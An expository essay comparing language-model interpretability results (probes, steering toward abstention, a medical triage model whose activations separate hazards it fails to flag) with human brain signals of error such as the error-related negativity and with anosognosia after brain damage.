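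Several things weaken this result. The two kinds of question came from different sources, and the probe may have detected differences in how they were written. Some of the unanswerable questions were matters of opinion, so a thoughtful reply to them is not a fabrication. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, and only 15 were checked by hand. The experiment included no steering, so it cannot show whether the answerability signal could have changed the replies.

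Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward abstaining on 4,000 questions about obscure facts. They sampled several answers to each question and called an error *uncertain* if the model rarely repeated it and *confident* if the model nearly always did. The table shows the change in abstentions, in percentage points, after steering along the mean-difference direction for "unknown".

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
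|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Random directions with the same side effects raised abstentions on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points. Here the best detector was also a good steering direction. It worked almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, though less well in Llama. But the model already abstained on most of the questions labelled "unknown", so the direction may have captured the upcoming abstention more than a lack of knowledge. That would explain why steering with it was so good at producing abstentions. It also had little effect on confident errors, which repeated sampling would not expose.

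Getting a model to answer correctly is harder than getting it to abstain. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models along directions meant to separate correct from incorrect answers, at six strengths each. None of the wrong answers became right. Their probes were weak, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and they steered at only one layer and one position, so a better intervention might have corrected some errors. They also did not count refusals as successes. According to Kazei, we should expect a difference because a model can always produce the opening of a refusal, but it can give the right answer only if it has the fact.

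## Brain signals of error with and without correction

When people press the wrong key in a fast task, they often correct themselves within about a quarter of a second. Before they do, electrodes on the scalp record a brief negative voltage, called the *error-related negativity* (ERN), that is larger after mistakes than after correct responses. The ERN can appear after mistakes that people do not notice, and patients with damage to one part of the frontal lobe still produce it but correct fewer of their errors. This resembles the result in language models, where activations gave some indication that an answer was wrong but steering never corrected it. Both findings might mean that the system detects errors but does not use that information to correct them.

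### How researchers record the ERN

Researchers often produce such mistakes with the flanker task, in which people press a left or right key to show which way an arrow points. Other arrows, called *flankers*, surround it. When the flankers point the opposite way, people who are hurrying sometimes press the key that matches them instead. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltage at dozens of points on the scalp during the task.

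Most of the voltage on any one trial has nothing to do with the mistake. Researchers therefore align the recordings to the key press, average them separately for errors and correct responses, and subtract:

ERN = average voltage after errors − average voltage after correct responses

Averaging 100 trials reduces the random variation to a tenth of its single-trial level. The ERN peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the mistaken response, toward the front and middle of the scalp (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020, *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*). Some researchers use "ERN" for the voltage after errors alone, without the subtraction, and in some patients the two measures give different results.

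An electrode cannot show directly where in the brain a voltage comes from, but most estimates place the source of the ERN in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans in *Anterior cingulate cortex, error detection, and the online monitoring of performance* (1998) showed activity in the anterior cingulate during errors, and also during correct responses when two responses were competing. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, note that theories about how this region handles such conflict rest largely on correlations from scans. Studying patients with damage to the region tests these theories more directly.

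### Conflict or prediction error

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) explain the ERN as a result of competition between responses. The brain keeps processing the arrow after the key press, so the correct response may become active while the mistaken one still is. In its simplest form, the conflict between them is

conflict = a_left × a_right

where a_left and a_right are how strongly the two responses are active. The product is high only when both are active. On a correct trial, most of the conflict comes before the key press, but after a mistake it rises as the correct response catches up. On this account, a correction is already under way when the ERN peaks, so the peak cannot be what starts it.

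Holroyd and Coles (2002) instead explain the ERN as a *prediction error*, a quantity from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward expected before the response, V(s′) is the reward expected after it, r is any reward received immediately, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. A mistake lowers the expected reward and makes δ negative, which could help a person learn to respond better. But δ is a single number for how much worse things have become, so it does not identify which key would have been right.

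### Becoming aware of an error

A second wave, the *error positivity* (Pe), appears about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake, farther back on the scalp. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011) had 14 adults press a second key whenever they noticed a mistake. A Pe appeared only after errors they noticed.

Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Error awareness and the insula*, describe people as becoming aware of a mistake once enough evidence of it has accumulated. The evidence can include the brain's own copy of the motor command, the feel of the movement and changes in heart rate. On their account, the ERN reflects single pieces of evidence and the Pe reflects the running total.

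An error-related negativity (ERN), awareness of the mistake, an immediate correction and a later adjustment, such as slowing down on the next trial, often occur together. But experiments can separate them, so they may not be steps in one process.

### Mistakes that people do not notice

In 2001 Nieuwenhuis and colleagues used the *antisaccade task*, in which people must look away from a light that appears to one side. Their eyes sometimes jump toward it first, often without their noticing. The ERN was as large after unnoticed errors as after noticed ones. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* explains that this result was striking because the brain seemed to have registered both what the person should have done and what they did, without the person becoming aware of the difference.

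But people usually correct these unnoticed errors, so an ERN without awareness in the antisaccade task usually still comes with a correction. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, 14 people made errors on 27.5% of antisaccade trials and noticed about half of them. They immediately looked to the correct side after 93.1% of the unnoticed errors, compared with 63.5% of the noticed ones. Klein and colleagues suggest that a short glance, corrected at once, leaves people with little evidence that they made a mistake. The quick correction may be part of why they don't notice.

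Researchers disagree about whether the ERN is unrelated to awareness. Several studies found a larger ERN after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, often using stimuli that were degraded or quickly covered by another image. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, point out that when people cannot see a stimulus well, their brains have little information about the correct response. This could both weaken the ERN and make the mistake harder to notice, without either causing the other.

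Kirschner and colleagues avoided this problem by using clearly visible numbers. People pressed one key for numbers below 55 and another for numbers above it, but pressed a third key for 49, 62 and any number that repeated the previous one. After each response, they judged whether it had been right. Errors made up 12.7% of responses, and people noticed 58% of them. In the 32 people with EEG recordings, the ERN was somewhat larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant at first (p = 0.057), but became significant (p = 0.036) once the researchers allowed for the varying delay before each number.

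The way people report their errors could also hide a real difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors. If people press a button only when they notice a mistake, they may not press it for mistakes they merely suspect, so half-noticed errors could be counted as unnoticed. This is the same criterion problem as in blindsight.

### When the signal no longer marks errors

In 2000 Gehring and Knight studied patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The patients had trouble correcting their mistakes, and they produced a similar negative voltage after mistakes and after correct responses. A signal that is equally large in both cases has a sensitivity of zero, so no other part of the brain could use it to decide when to correct a response. The study is therefore not a clear case of detection without correction. Gehring and Knight proposed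 that the anterior cingulate produces the voltage by default when the lateral prefrontal cortex does not supply information about which response fits the stimulus.

Maier and colleagues found much the same pattern in a group of seven men with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which lies in front of the dorsal part, and to neighbouring areas. They compared this group with seven healthy men and seven with damage outside the frontal lobes. All the participants did the flanker task and said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong) after each response. The table shows the average voltage around the time of the key press, in microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt).

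| Group | Errors | Correct responses | Difference (ERN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostral cingulate damage | −3.7 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | −6.1 | 4.4 | −10.6 |
| Healthy | −4.4 | 5.2 | −9.6 |

The voltage difference between error and correct trials was much smaller in the men with rostral damage, mainly because their voltage on correct trials had turned negative. Voltage on error trials did not differ reliably between the groups, so someone looking only at those trials might have concluded that the signal was intact.

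These patients still recognised their mistakes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their judgments scored 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the healthy men and 0.98 for the other patients. The groups also did not differ reliably in how often they corrected themselves. If the negative voltage itself made people aware of mistakes, the men with rostral damage should have called many of their correct responses wrong, but they did not.

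### Slower corrections after medial frontal damage

Swick and Turken (2002) described a patient who had a small area of damage in the dorsal anterior cingulate, where the ERN probably arises, and whose ERN was reduced. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) report in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction* that the patient corrected slightly fewer errors than normal but still slowed down after them. Competing responses also affected the patient's behaviour in the usual way. This does not fit well with the conflict account, which suggests that problems with conflict and errors should occur together.

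Modirrousta and Fellows tested five patients with damage centred on the same region and 19 healthy people. When asked to correct their mistakes in the flanker task, the patients corrected 66% and the healthy people 68%. But the patients took an average of 709 milliseconds per correction, compared with 223 for the healthy people. In another test, both groups reported 81% of the times a frame around the arrows blinked, so a general difficulty with doing two things at once does not explain the delay.

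Modirrousta and Fellows suggest that fast corrections rely on a copy of the motor command, which lets the brain identify a wrong movement before or while it happens. Patients who have lost this route could still recognise the mistake afterwards and correct it more slowly. However, the patients saw the arrows for longer than the healthy people and had more time to respond, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The researchers also recorded no EEG, so they could not show that a reduced ERN accompanied the delay.

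It is less clear how well these patients could report their mistakes. The four who could do that version of the task reported 43% of them, compared with 64% for the healthy people. Modirrousta and Fellows treat this ability as intact because the difference was not statistically significant. But with so few patients, the 95% range for the true difference runs from the patients reporting about 8 percentage points more of their mistakes than healthy people to about 50 points fewer. Maier and colleagues' results are better evidence that awareness of errors can survive damage to the medial frontal lobe.

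The lateral and medial patients form at best an imperfect double dissociation, in which the lateral patients have an ERN but few corrections and the medial patients have corrections but a weak ERN. The lateral patients' voltage no longer differed between mistakes and correct responses, and the corrections that Modirrousta and Fellows timed in medial patients were about three times slower than normal.

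### Knowing an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

Healthy people can also notice an error without a measurable ERN. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, showed people a row of letters and asked them to press one of three keys for the letter in the middle. People knew that the flanking letters always belonged to a different key. On a third of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Anyone who pressed the flankers' key on those trials had to be wrong, but could not know which of the other two keys was right.

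The main analysis included only the 21 of 33 participants who reported more than 40% of these mistakes. This group reported 81.6% of the mistakes, similar to the 84.0% they reported when the middle letter was visible. Their Pe was also about as large as usual, at 2.4 µV, but their ERN was only −0.08 µV, compared with −1.75 µV when the middle letter was visible for a quarter of a second.

These people detected an error but could not correct it because they lacked the right answer, not because their brains failed to act on the detection. Similarly, a language model can decline a question when it does not have the fact needed to answer it.

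The evidence that the ERN was completely absent is weaker. Trials without a middle letter had no correct responses, so Dumsky and colleagues compared the mistakes on them with correct responses from trials that showed the letter for 133 milliseconds. The estimated difference was −0.08 µV, with a margin of error of about 0.5 µV, almost as large as the ERN on the 133-millisecond trials (0.55 µV). When they used correct responses to letters shown for longer, the mistakes showed a small but statistically significant negative voltage. They attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct responses.

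The other 12 people had a smaller Pe. On the accumulation account, needing more evidence before calling a response wrong would not explain this, because a stricter criterion would reduce the number of reports without changing the average Pe. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that these people did not notice that they had pressed the flankers' key, or did not apply the rule that this was always wrong.

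### Slowing down after a mistake

People often respond more slowly after an error, as if they were taking more care. Maier and colleagues measured this *post-error slowing* by comparing correct responses just before and just after each error:

slowing = response time after the error − response time before it

This comparison reduces distortion from gradual changes in speed during a long session. People slowed by an average of 39 milliseconds, with no reliable difference between the groups. Among the healthy men and those with damage outside the frontal lobes, error rates were about 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower after a mistake than after a correct response. The men with rostral damage also slowed down, but their error rate was 1.8 points higher after a mistake.

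Maier and colleagues take this as evidence that the ERN difference helps people adjust after errors. That is possible, but the damage averaged 48 cubic centimetres and could have disrupted the ERN and the adjustment separately. The comparison also included only six of the seven patients, because the seventh had no uncorrected errors to analyse.

In the number task, people slowed by about 11.5 milliseconds after errors they noticed, but not after those they missed. Kirschner and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy after either. They also varied the print size of the numbers, so that a small number could appear in large print. Mismatches between size and value slowed people more after noticed errors than after correct responses, whereas better concentration should have made them slow people less. Slowing may therefore be partly a general reaction to a rare and unwelcome event, so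 its absence after unnoticed errors does not show that the brain missed a useful correction.

The ERN also predicted poorly how much people slowed down. People with a larger increase in the ERN after noticed errors tended to slow more (a correlation of −0.39, negative because the ERN is a negative voltage). But within one person, the EEG signal after a particular error did not predict the speed of the next response.

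### Reading the scalp and reading activations

In probing terms, the ERN is a difference between two class averages, measured at a few points on the scalp. Kirschner and colleagues trained a classifier on the voltages across the whole scalp to predict whether a person would report noticing an error. It was right 63.8% of the time (chance was 50%) and did best about 258 milliseconds after the mistake, when the Pe occurs. This is close to training a probe to tell a model's correct answers from its mistaken ones. In both cases, an observer chooses which examples to compare and finds a pattern that separates them.

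An ERN without a correction does not show that one part of the brain sent a warning and another failed to act on it. The ERN is a voltage recorded at the scalp, where electrodes pick up the combined activity of very many nerve cells. The parts of the brain that prepare a correction receive signals from other nerve cells, not the scalp voltage, and the cells that contribute most to the ERN may have little to do with correcting the response. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that a similar voltage appears when people only watch someone else make a mistake and have no response of their own to correct.

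A probe reads the same activations that a model's later layers compute with, so it is closer to the system's working parts than the error-related negativity (ERN) is. Researchers can also test the probe's direction by steering the model along it, but they cannot remove the ERN from a person's brain without changing anything else.

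## A medical triage model that misses hazards its activations distinguish

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use steering to stop language models from missing medical hazards. They asked the models whether a patient's message or notes contained a hazard that required action, such as a severe allergic reaction. Of the 400 cases, 144 were hazards and 256 were benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model with 28 layers, flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), along with 40 of the benign cases. But a linear probe trained on the model's activations distinguished hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982.

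Basu and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap and put it at 53 percentage points. They tried four methods to close it. With the best one, Qwen caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught.

### What counted as a miss

One physician wrote 200 of the cases. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every case. The models replied in their own words, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911", "same day" and "call your doctor". A reply with none of these phrases counted as finding no hazard.

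In the prompt, a care coordinator had passed on the message, so the models often wrote about the patient in the third person. "Contact the patient's healthcare provider" may be sound advice, but it matched none of the phrases. When Basu and colleagues refined the search, Qwen's hit rate rose from 45% (65 hazards) to 73% (105). The phrase list therefore seems to have caused about half of the 79 misses. A looser search can also match more replies to benign cases, so the higher hit rate alone doesn't show how well Qwen distinguished hazards from benign cases.

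The list is also a poor fit for some hazards. Privacy problems made up 21 of the 144, and for these the right advice may be to withhold information rather than to call a doctor.

Basu and colleagues argue that the list affects steered and unsteered replies equally and so does not bias the comparison. But if steering only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", that would count as recovering a hazard. The results for all four methods depend on the original list.

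### Four attempts at correction

The table shows how many missed hazards each method recovered and how many correct detections it lost. The first two rows cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Missed hazards recovered | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts off (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
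| Hazard features from autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random features from autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
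| Random direction, strength 5 (Qwen) | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The first method used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has a *concept bottleneck*. Part of its computation passes through 33,732 named concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and researchers can overwrite these activations while the model runs. For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and set them to one of five values. Setting them to 0 worked best, which is odd if the concepts help the model notice hazards.

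Switching off random concepts recovered more hazards and also lost more detections. The average concept had an activation of only about 0.0001, so switching it off should have done almost nothing, and these changes were more likely caused by chance than by the intervention. The original replies involved random sampling, so the model could answer the same case differently on a second attempt. With random concepts off, it caught 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught before, so its first answer hardly predicted its second. The experiment did not include a repeat run without an intervention, which would have shown how many answers change by chance.

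### An autoencoder trained on 400 cases

For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14. Of its 16,384 features, 3,695 differed reliably between hazards and benign cases. They set the 20 features most closely associated with hazards to their average level in caught hazards, and then to twice that level. Neither setting made the model catch a hazard it had missed or miss one it had caught, nor did changing random features. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

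The cause may be the autoencoder itself, which learned from only the 62,662 tokens in the same 400 cases, fewer than four tokens per feature. Researchers usually train autoencoders on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. In one test, they trained an autoencoder on 5 million tokens, about 80 times as many as in the triage study, and only 2% of its features closely matched those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million. Some other measures of quality held up well at 5 million, so an autoencoder trained on a small dataset may still be useful for some purposes.

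This autoencoder was also not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token, compared with 50 or 100 in the autoencoders that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides for other Qwen models. Basu and colleagues wrote that no ready-made autoencoder existed for Qwen 2.5 7B. One now exists, Neuronpedia's *qwen2.5-7b-it · 11-resid-post-aa*, which has 131,072 features and was trained on a large collection of general text.

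Basu and colleagues' method, as described, replaced Qwen's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. A poor reconstruction would probably have altered a few replies, whichever features the researchers chose. Roy and colleagues, whose steering of the same Qwen model also corrected no errors, warn that code for intercepting activations can fail without producing an error message. Basu and colleagues describe no check that their change reached the later layers. Without such a check, a result of exactly zero is weak evidence that the features cannot control triage.

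### Pushing from missed toward caught

The third and fourth methods are nearly the same. In both, Basu and colleagues subtracted Qwen's average activations for missed hazards from its average for caught ones, then added the resulting direction at the last token as the model generated its reply.

They chose the layer for the third method with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output weights to an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest there. Words such as "ambulance" and "emergency" never ranked near the top. Even for caught hazards, the average rank of these words at the final layer was 13,380 out of 152,064 tokens, which is not very surprising, since a reply would seldom begin with "ambulance". But the ranks differed between caught and missed hazards, most clearly at layer 22, so they steered there. They used layer 23 for the fourth method because the probe worked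 best at that layer.

At strength 1, neither direction gave a net gain, nor did a random one. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction gave a net gain of 10 hazards, while a random direction gave a net loss of 6. At strength 10, the layer 23 direction's net gain was 15, which raised the hit rate from 45% to 56%, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. The gain was still growing at the strongest push they tried, so this method may be able to recover more than 19 of the 79 hazards.

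These results show the effect of steering on hazards but not on benign cases. Steering that made Qwen recommend urgent care more readily for everyone would also recover hazards, as a lower threshold would, without making it better at telling hazards from benign cases. The 19 recovered hazards could have come with many new false alarms.

The choice of steering direction limits the result even more. The probe with the high AUC separates hazards from benign cases, but Basu and colleagues never steered along the direction for that distinction. They steered along the difference between caught and missed hazards, which had a cosine of 0.50 with the hazard-versus-benign direction. Their experiments therefore don't test whether the state the probe detects controls what Qwen recommends. An obvious next step would be to steer along the mean difference between hazards and benign cases, since steering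 along mean differences usually worked at least as well as steering with the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

### Does the model detect its own misses?

The direction at layer 23 separated caught from missed hazards with an AUC of 0.814. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that the model "knows that it knows" about a hazard but still fails to act. If they are right, the signal along this direction would resemble an error-related negativity (ERN) that leads to no correction.

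But the ERN follows a response and distinguishes mistakes from correct answers, whereas this direction comes from activations that precede the answer, and only from hazard cases. If Qwen flags a case when the evidence of danger passes some threshold, caught hazards will have more evidence on average than missed ones, so anything that tracks the evidence will separate the two groups. The direction may therefore reflect how urgent a case looked, or what Qwen was about to write, without any signal that the answer would be wrong. Given the phrase list, it may even reflect whether Qwen was about to address the patient or the care coordinator.

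A better test for an error signal would compare the 79 missed hazards with the 216 benign cases that Qwen correctly left unflagged. Qwen gave the same kind of answer to both, so a difference in its activations could not just reflect the answer it was about to give.

The AUC of 0.814 may also be too high, because Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from all 144 hazards and describe no separate cases for testing it. A difference between averages always fits some of the chance variation in the cases it comes from. The two groups were 0.97 standard deviations apart along the direction. Splitting 144 cases at random into groups of 65 and 79 would typically produce a separation that large if activations varied independently and equally in 34 dimensions. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, although they vary far more in some than in others.

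### A gap between two different scales

The 53-point gap is the difference between an AUC of 0.982 and a hit rate of 0.451. Only the hit rate depends on the decision criterion, so the difference has no clear meaning.

The calculations that follow are not in the paper, but they use only its published figures. Qwen's hit rate was 0.451 and its *specificity*, the share of benign cases it left unflagged, was 0.844. In the textbook model with equal variances, where z is the inverse of Φ:

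d′ = z(0.451) + z(0.844) ≈ −0.12 + 1.01 = 0.89

AUC = Φ(0.89/√2) ≈ 0.735

On the AUC scale, the probe is therefore ahead of Qwen's answers by about 25 points rather than the published 53. The gap in hit rates is larger. If the probe raised false alarms as often as Qwen did, the same model predicts that it would catch about 97% of hazards, 52 points more than Qwen. This is close to the published figure only by coincidence. The probe's accuracy was 96% and Qwen's was 70%, a comparison that requires no assumption about variances.

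All three comparisons favour the probe, but the problem with the phrase list affects them too. With the refined search, Basu and colleagues' subtraction gives 25 points instead of 53, and it still compares an AUC with a hit rate.

### Physician-written cases and real messages

Hazards and benign cases came mostly from different places, so a probe could do well by recognising who wrote the text:

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
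|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would catch 92% of hazards and leave 73% of benign cases unflagged. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two figures, here about 0.83. The rule would also be right on 80% of cases, more than Qwen. The paper's appendix gives the probe's results at every layer but not separately for the two sources.

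Still, the published AUC limits how much the source can explain. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case, and an AUC of 0.982 means the probe put about 680 of these pairs in the wrong order. Only 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs consist of two physician-written cases. Even if all 680 mistakes were among them, the probe would have an AUC of about 0.92 on physician-written cases alone, so it must have picked up more than the source. The limit is approximate because the published figure combines five rounds of training and testing.

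Mixing the sources also made Qwen's own answers look better, because Qwen raised far fewer false alarms on the real messages. On the physician-written cases alone, its hit rate was 47% and its specificity 68%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.61. Accounting for the source therefore doesn't close the gap, and it widens the gap for the physician-written cases.

A more serious alternative is that the probe detects vocabulary. It already had an AUC of 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little more than look up each word. It classified 382 of the 400 cases correctly there, compared with 385 at layer 23. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole input, which at layer 0 mostly shows which words are present. In the logic test, by contrast, the earliest layers held little of the signal. Much of the triage probe's success may come from drug names and symptoms that appear mainly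 in hazard cases. Those words are available to Qwen, but their presence does not show that Qwen represents the danger to the patient.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, avoided mixing sources by using 60 cases from a single set written by clinicians. They used linear probes to test whether three other models represented that a case called for emergency care. On the text of the case, the probes reached AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token before the answer, the AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 in two Gemma models and to chance in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B may still have had access to the information, because later layers can draw on earlier tokens.

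This matters for the steering results because Basu and colleagues applied the probe to activations from the whole input but steered only at the last token. Steering there may come too late or miss the activations that hold the relevant information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried steering one of the Gemma models and changed at most 2 of 60 answers, but they steered along differences between multiple-choice and free-text prompts, not along a direction for urgency.

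### Oversight without correction

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and under draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, clinicians should be able to tell when a model is wrong. Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that seeing the model's internals is enough. They also warn against safety plans in which a person or program watches a model's activations and steps in to fix its mistakes.

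Asking for evidence is reasonable even if better steering would have recovered many more hazards. They also suggest that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models, which goes well beyond their evidence from two models of about 8 billion parameters and one task. They acknowledge that retraining a model, or steering several layers at once, might succeed where their methods failed.

They also propose using the probe only for monitoring, as an independent alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. Such an alarm is most useful on cases that Qwen passes as harmless, here the 79 missed hazards and 216 benign cases. Counting pairs as before, the probe must have ranked the hazard above the benign case in at least 96% of pairs. On this evidence, the probe is much more promising as an alarm than any of the four methods is as a way to correct Qwen.

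The alarm may not need access to activations. The result at layer 0 suggests that a simple classifier trained on the words of each case might do almost as well, but Basu and colleagues don't report that comparison. Roy and colleagues found that a simple method beat probes at detecting the same Qwen model's wrong answers to trivia questions. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words had an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the best probe. But the probe could raise a warning before the model had written anything.

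An alarm would also have to work on real messages, and the published figures are little help in judging whether this one would. If all of the probe's mistakes fell on pairs of real messages, its AUC on those messages could be as low as 0.70. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 messages contain a hazard, as in the real sample, and that the threshold is halfway between the two averages. In the textbook model, a probe with an AUC of 0.98 would catch about 56 of the 60 hazards and raise about 66 false alarms. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 would catch about 39 and raise more than 330 false alarms. The study had only 12 real hazards, far too few to tell which result a hospital should expect.

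## Anosognosia: patients who deny a paralysis or blindness

Qwen missed medical hazards in its replies even though its activations distinguished them from benign cases. Similarly, some people with brain damage fail to report a serious problem, such as a paralysed arm, although they partly adjust their behaviour to it. In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski named this unawareness *anosognosia*, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge".

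Most research on anosognosia concerns people who deny hemiplegia, a paralysis of one side of the body. They may say they can raise the paralyzed arm, walk or climb stairs, and some insist they have just moved a limb that stayed still (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025, *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*).

In *Anton syndrome*, which is almost the reverse of blindsight, a person who has gone completely blind does not realise it. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *When visual metacognition fails*, describe a patient who mistook a comb for a small exercise book and stood by his answer when the doctor suggested he was only remembering such a book. Another patient could not tell how many fingers the doctor was holding up but shouted that he could see well.

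### Frequency, damage and recovery

Estimates of how many people with hemiplegia deny it range from 15% to 54%, according to Beccherle and colleagues, partly because researchers assess denial in different ways. On a common four-point scale, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis unprompted and 1 if they mention it when asked about the strength of their limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after an examination demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it. Researchers usually count scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia.

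The rate of anosognosia also falls quickly with time. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates after right-hemisphere damage of 32% very soon after the stroke, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes 29 patients, typically first examined about a day after a stroke. Of the 22 re-examined within a week, 15 now admitted the paralysis.

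The damage is usually in the right hemisphere, which leaves the left side of the body paralysed. Interviews may exaggerate this imbalance, because damage to the left hemisphere often impairs the language patients need to answer questions. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions instead, 40% of 33 people with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia.

Anton syndrome usually follows damage to both occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, most often from a stroke. Patients tend to regain awareness of their blindness over days or weeks, although some have taken years.

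### Denial, indifference and neglect

Perhaps these patients know about the paralysis but cannot bear to face it. Babinski noticed that some patients who had dreaded paralysis for years seemed untroubled once they had it. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn argued that anosognosia was an unconscious defence against distress. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, relatives told them that, before the illness, patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than other patients had.

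A trick by Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran also fits this view. They told a patient that an injection would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes. The injection contained only salt water, but afterwards he said the arm was not moving. The same trick did not work on his healthy right arm. He may have found it easier to admit a paralysis that was temporary and had a harmless cause, though this was only one patient.

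Critical remarks such as "That is incorrect" improved patients' awareness of their paralysis, while praise had no effect. If anosognosia were simply a defence against distress, criticism should have strengthened the denial. A wish to avoid bad news also does not explain why damage to the right hemisphere causes anosognosia more often than damage to the left. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, still favours a motivational explanation and cites a proposal that would account for this imbalance. The proposal is that the right hemisphere helps people tolerate painful emotions, so damage there makes the truth harder to accept.

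People with *anosodiaphoria* admit a deficit but are unconcerned about it. *Visuospatial Neglect* notes that patients may keep making light of their impairments after awareness has improved. They report their deficits accurately, so they do not have anosognosia, although a doctor might mistake their cheerfulness for it.

Many patients with anosognosia also have spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space or of the body. A patient who only neglects the left arm will usually recognise that it is paralysed when someone places it on the right, where the patient does attend, but a patient with anosognosia will still deny the paralysis.

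### Do patients register the paralysis?

In 1995 Ramachandran let patients choose between a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, and a two-handed task with a bigger prize, such as tying a shoe. A patient with some hidden knowledge of the paralysis should have chosen the one-handed task, but the patients consistently chose the two-handed one (Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, 2018, *Unawareness for Motor Impairment and Distorted Perception of Task Difficulty*). However, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* mentions other patients who deny the paralysis but avoid tasks that require the paralyzed limb.

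Later experiments looked for less deliberate signs. The table counts only patients with anosognosia.

| Task | Sign of registering the paralysis | Showed it | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting large objects | Gripping toward the middle | 5 | 7 |
| Completing sentences | Slower when they concern disability | 6 | 1 |
| Reaching with the paralysed hand | Using the good hand to help it | 7 | 22 |
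| Everyday two-handed actions | Finding a one-handed method | 0 | 2 |

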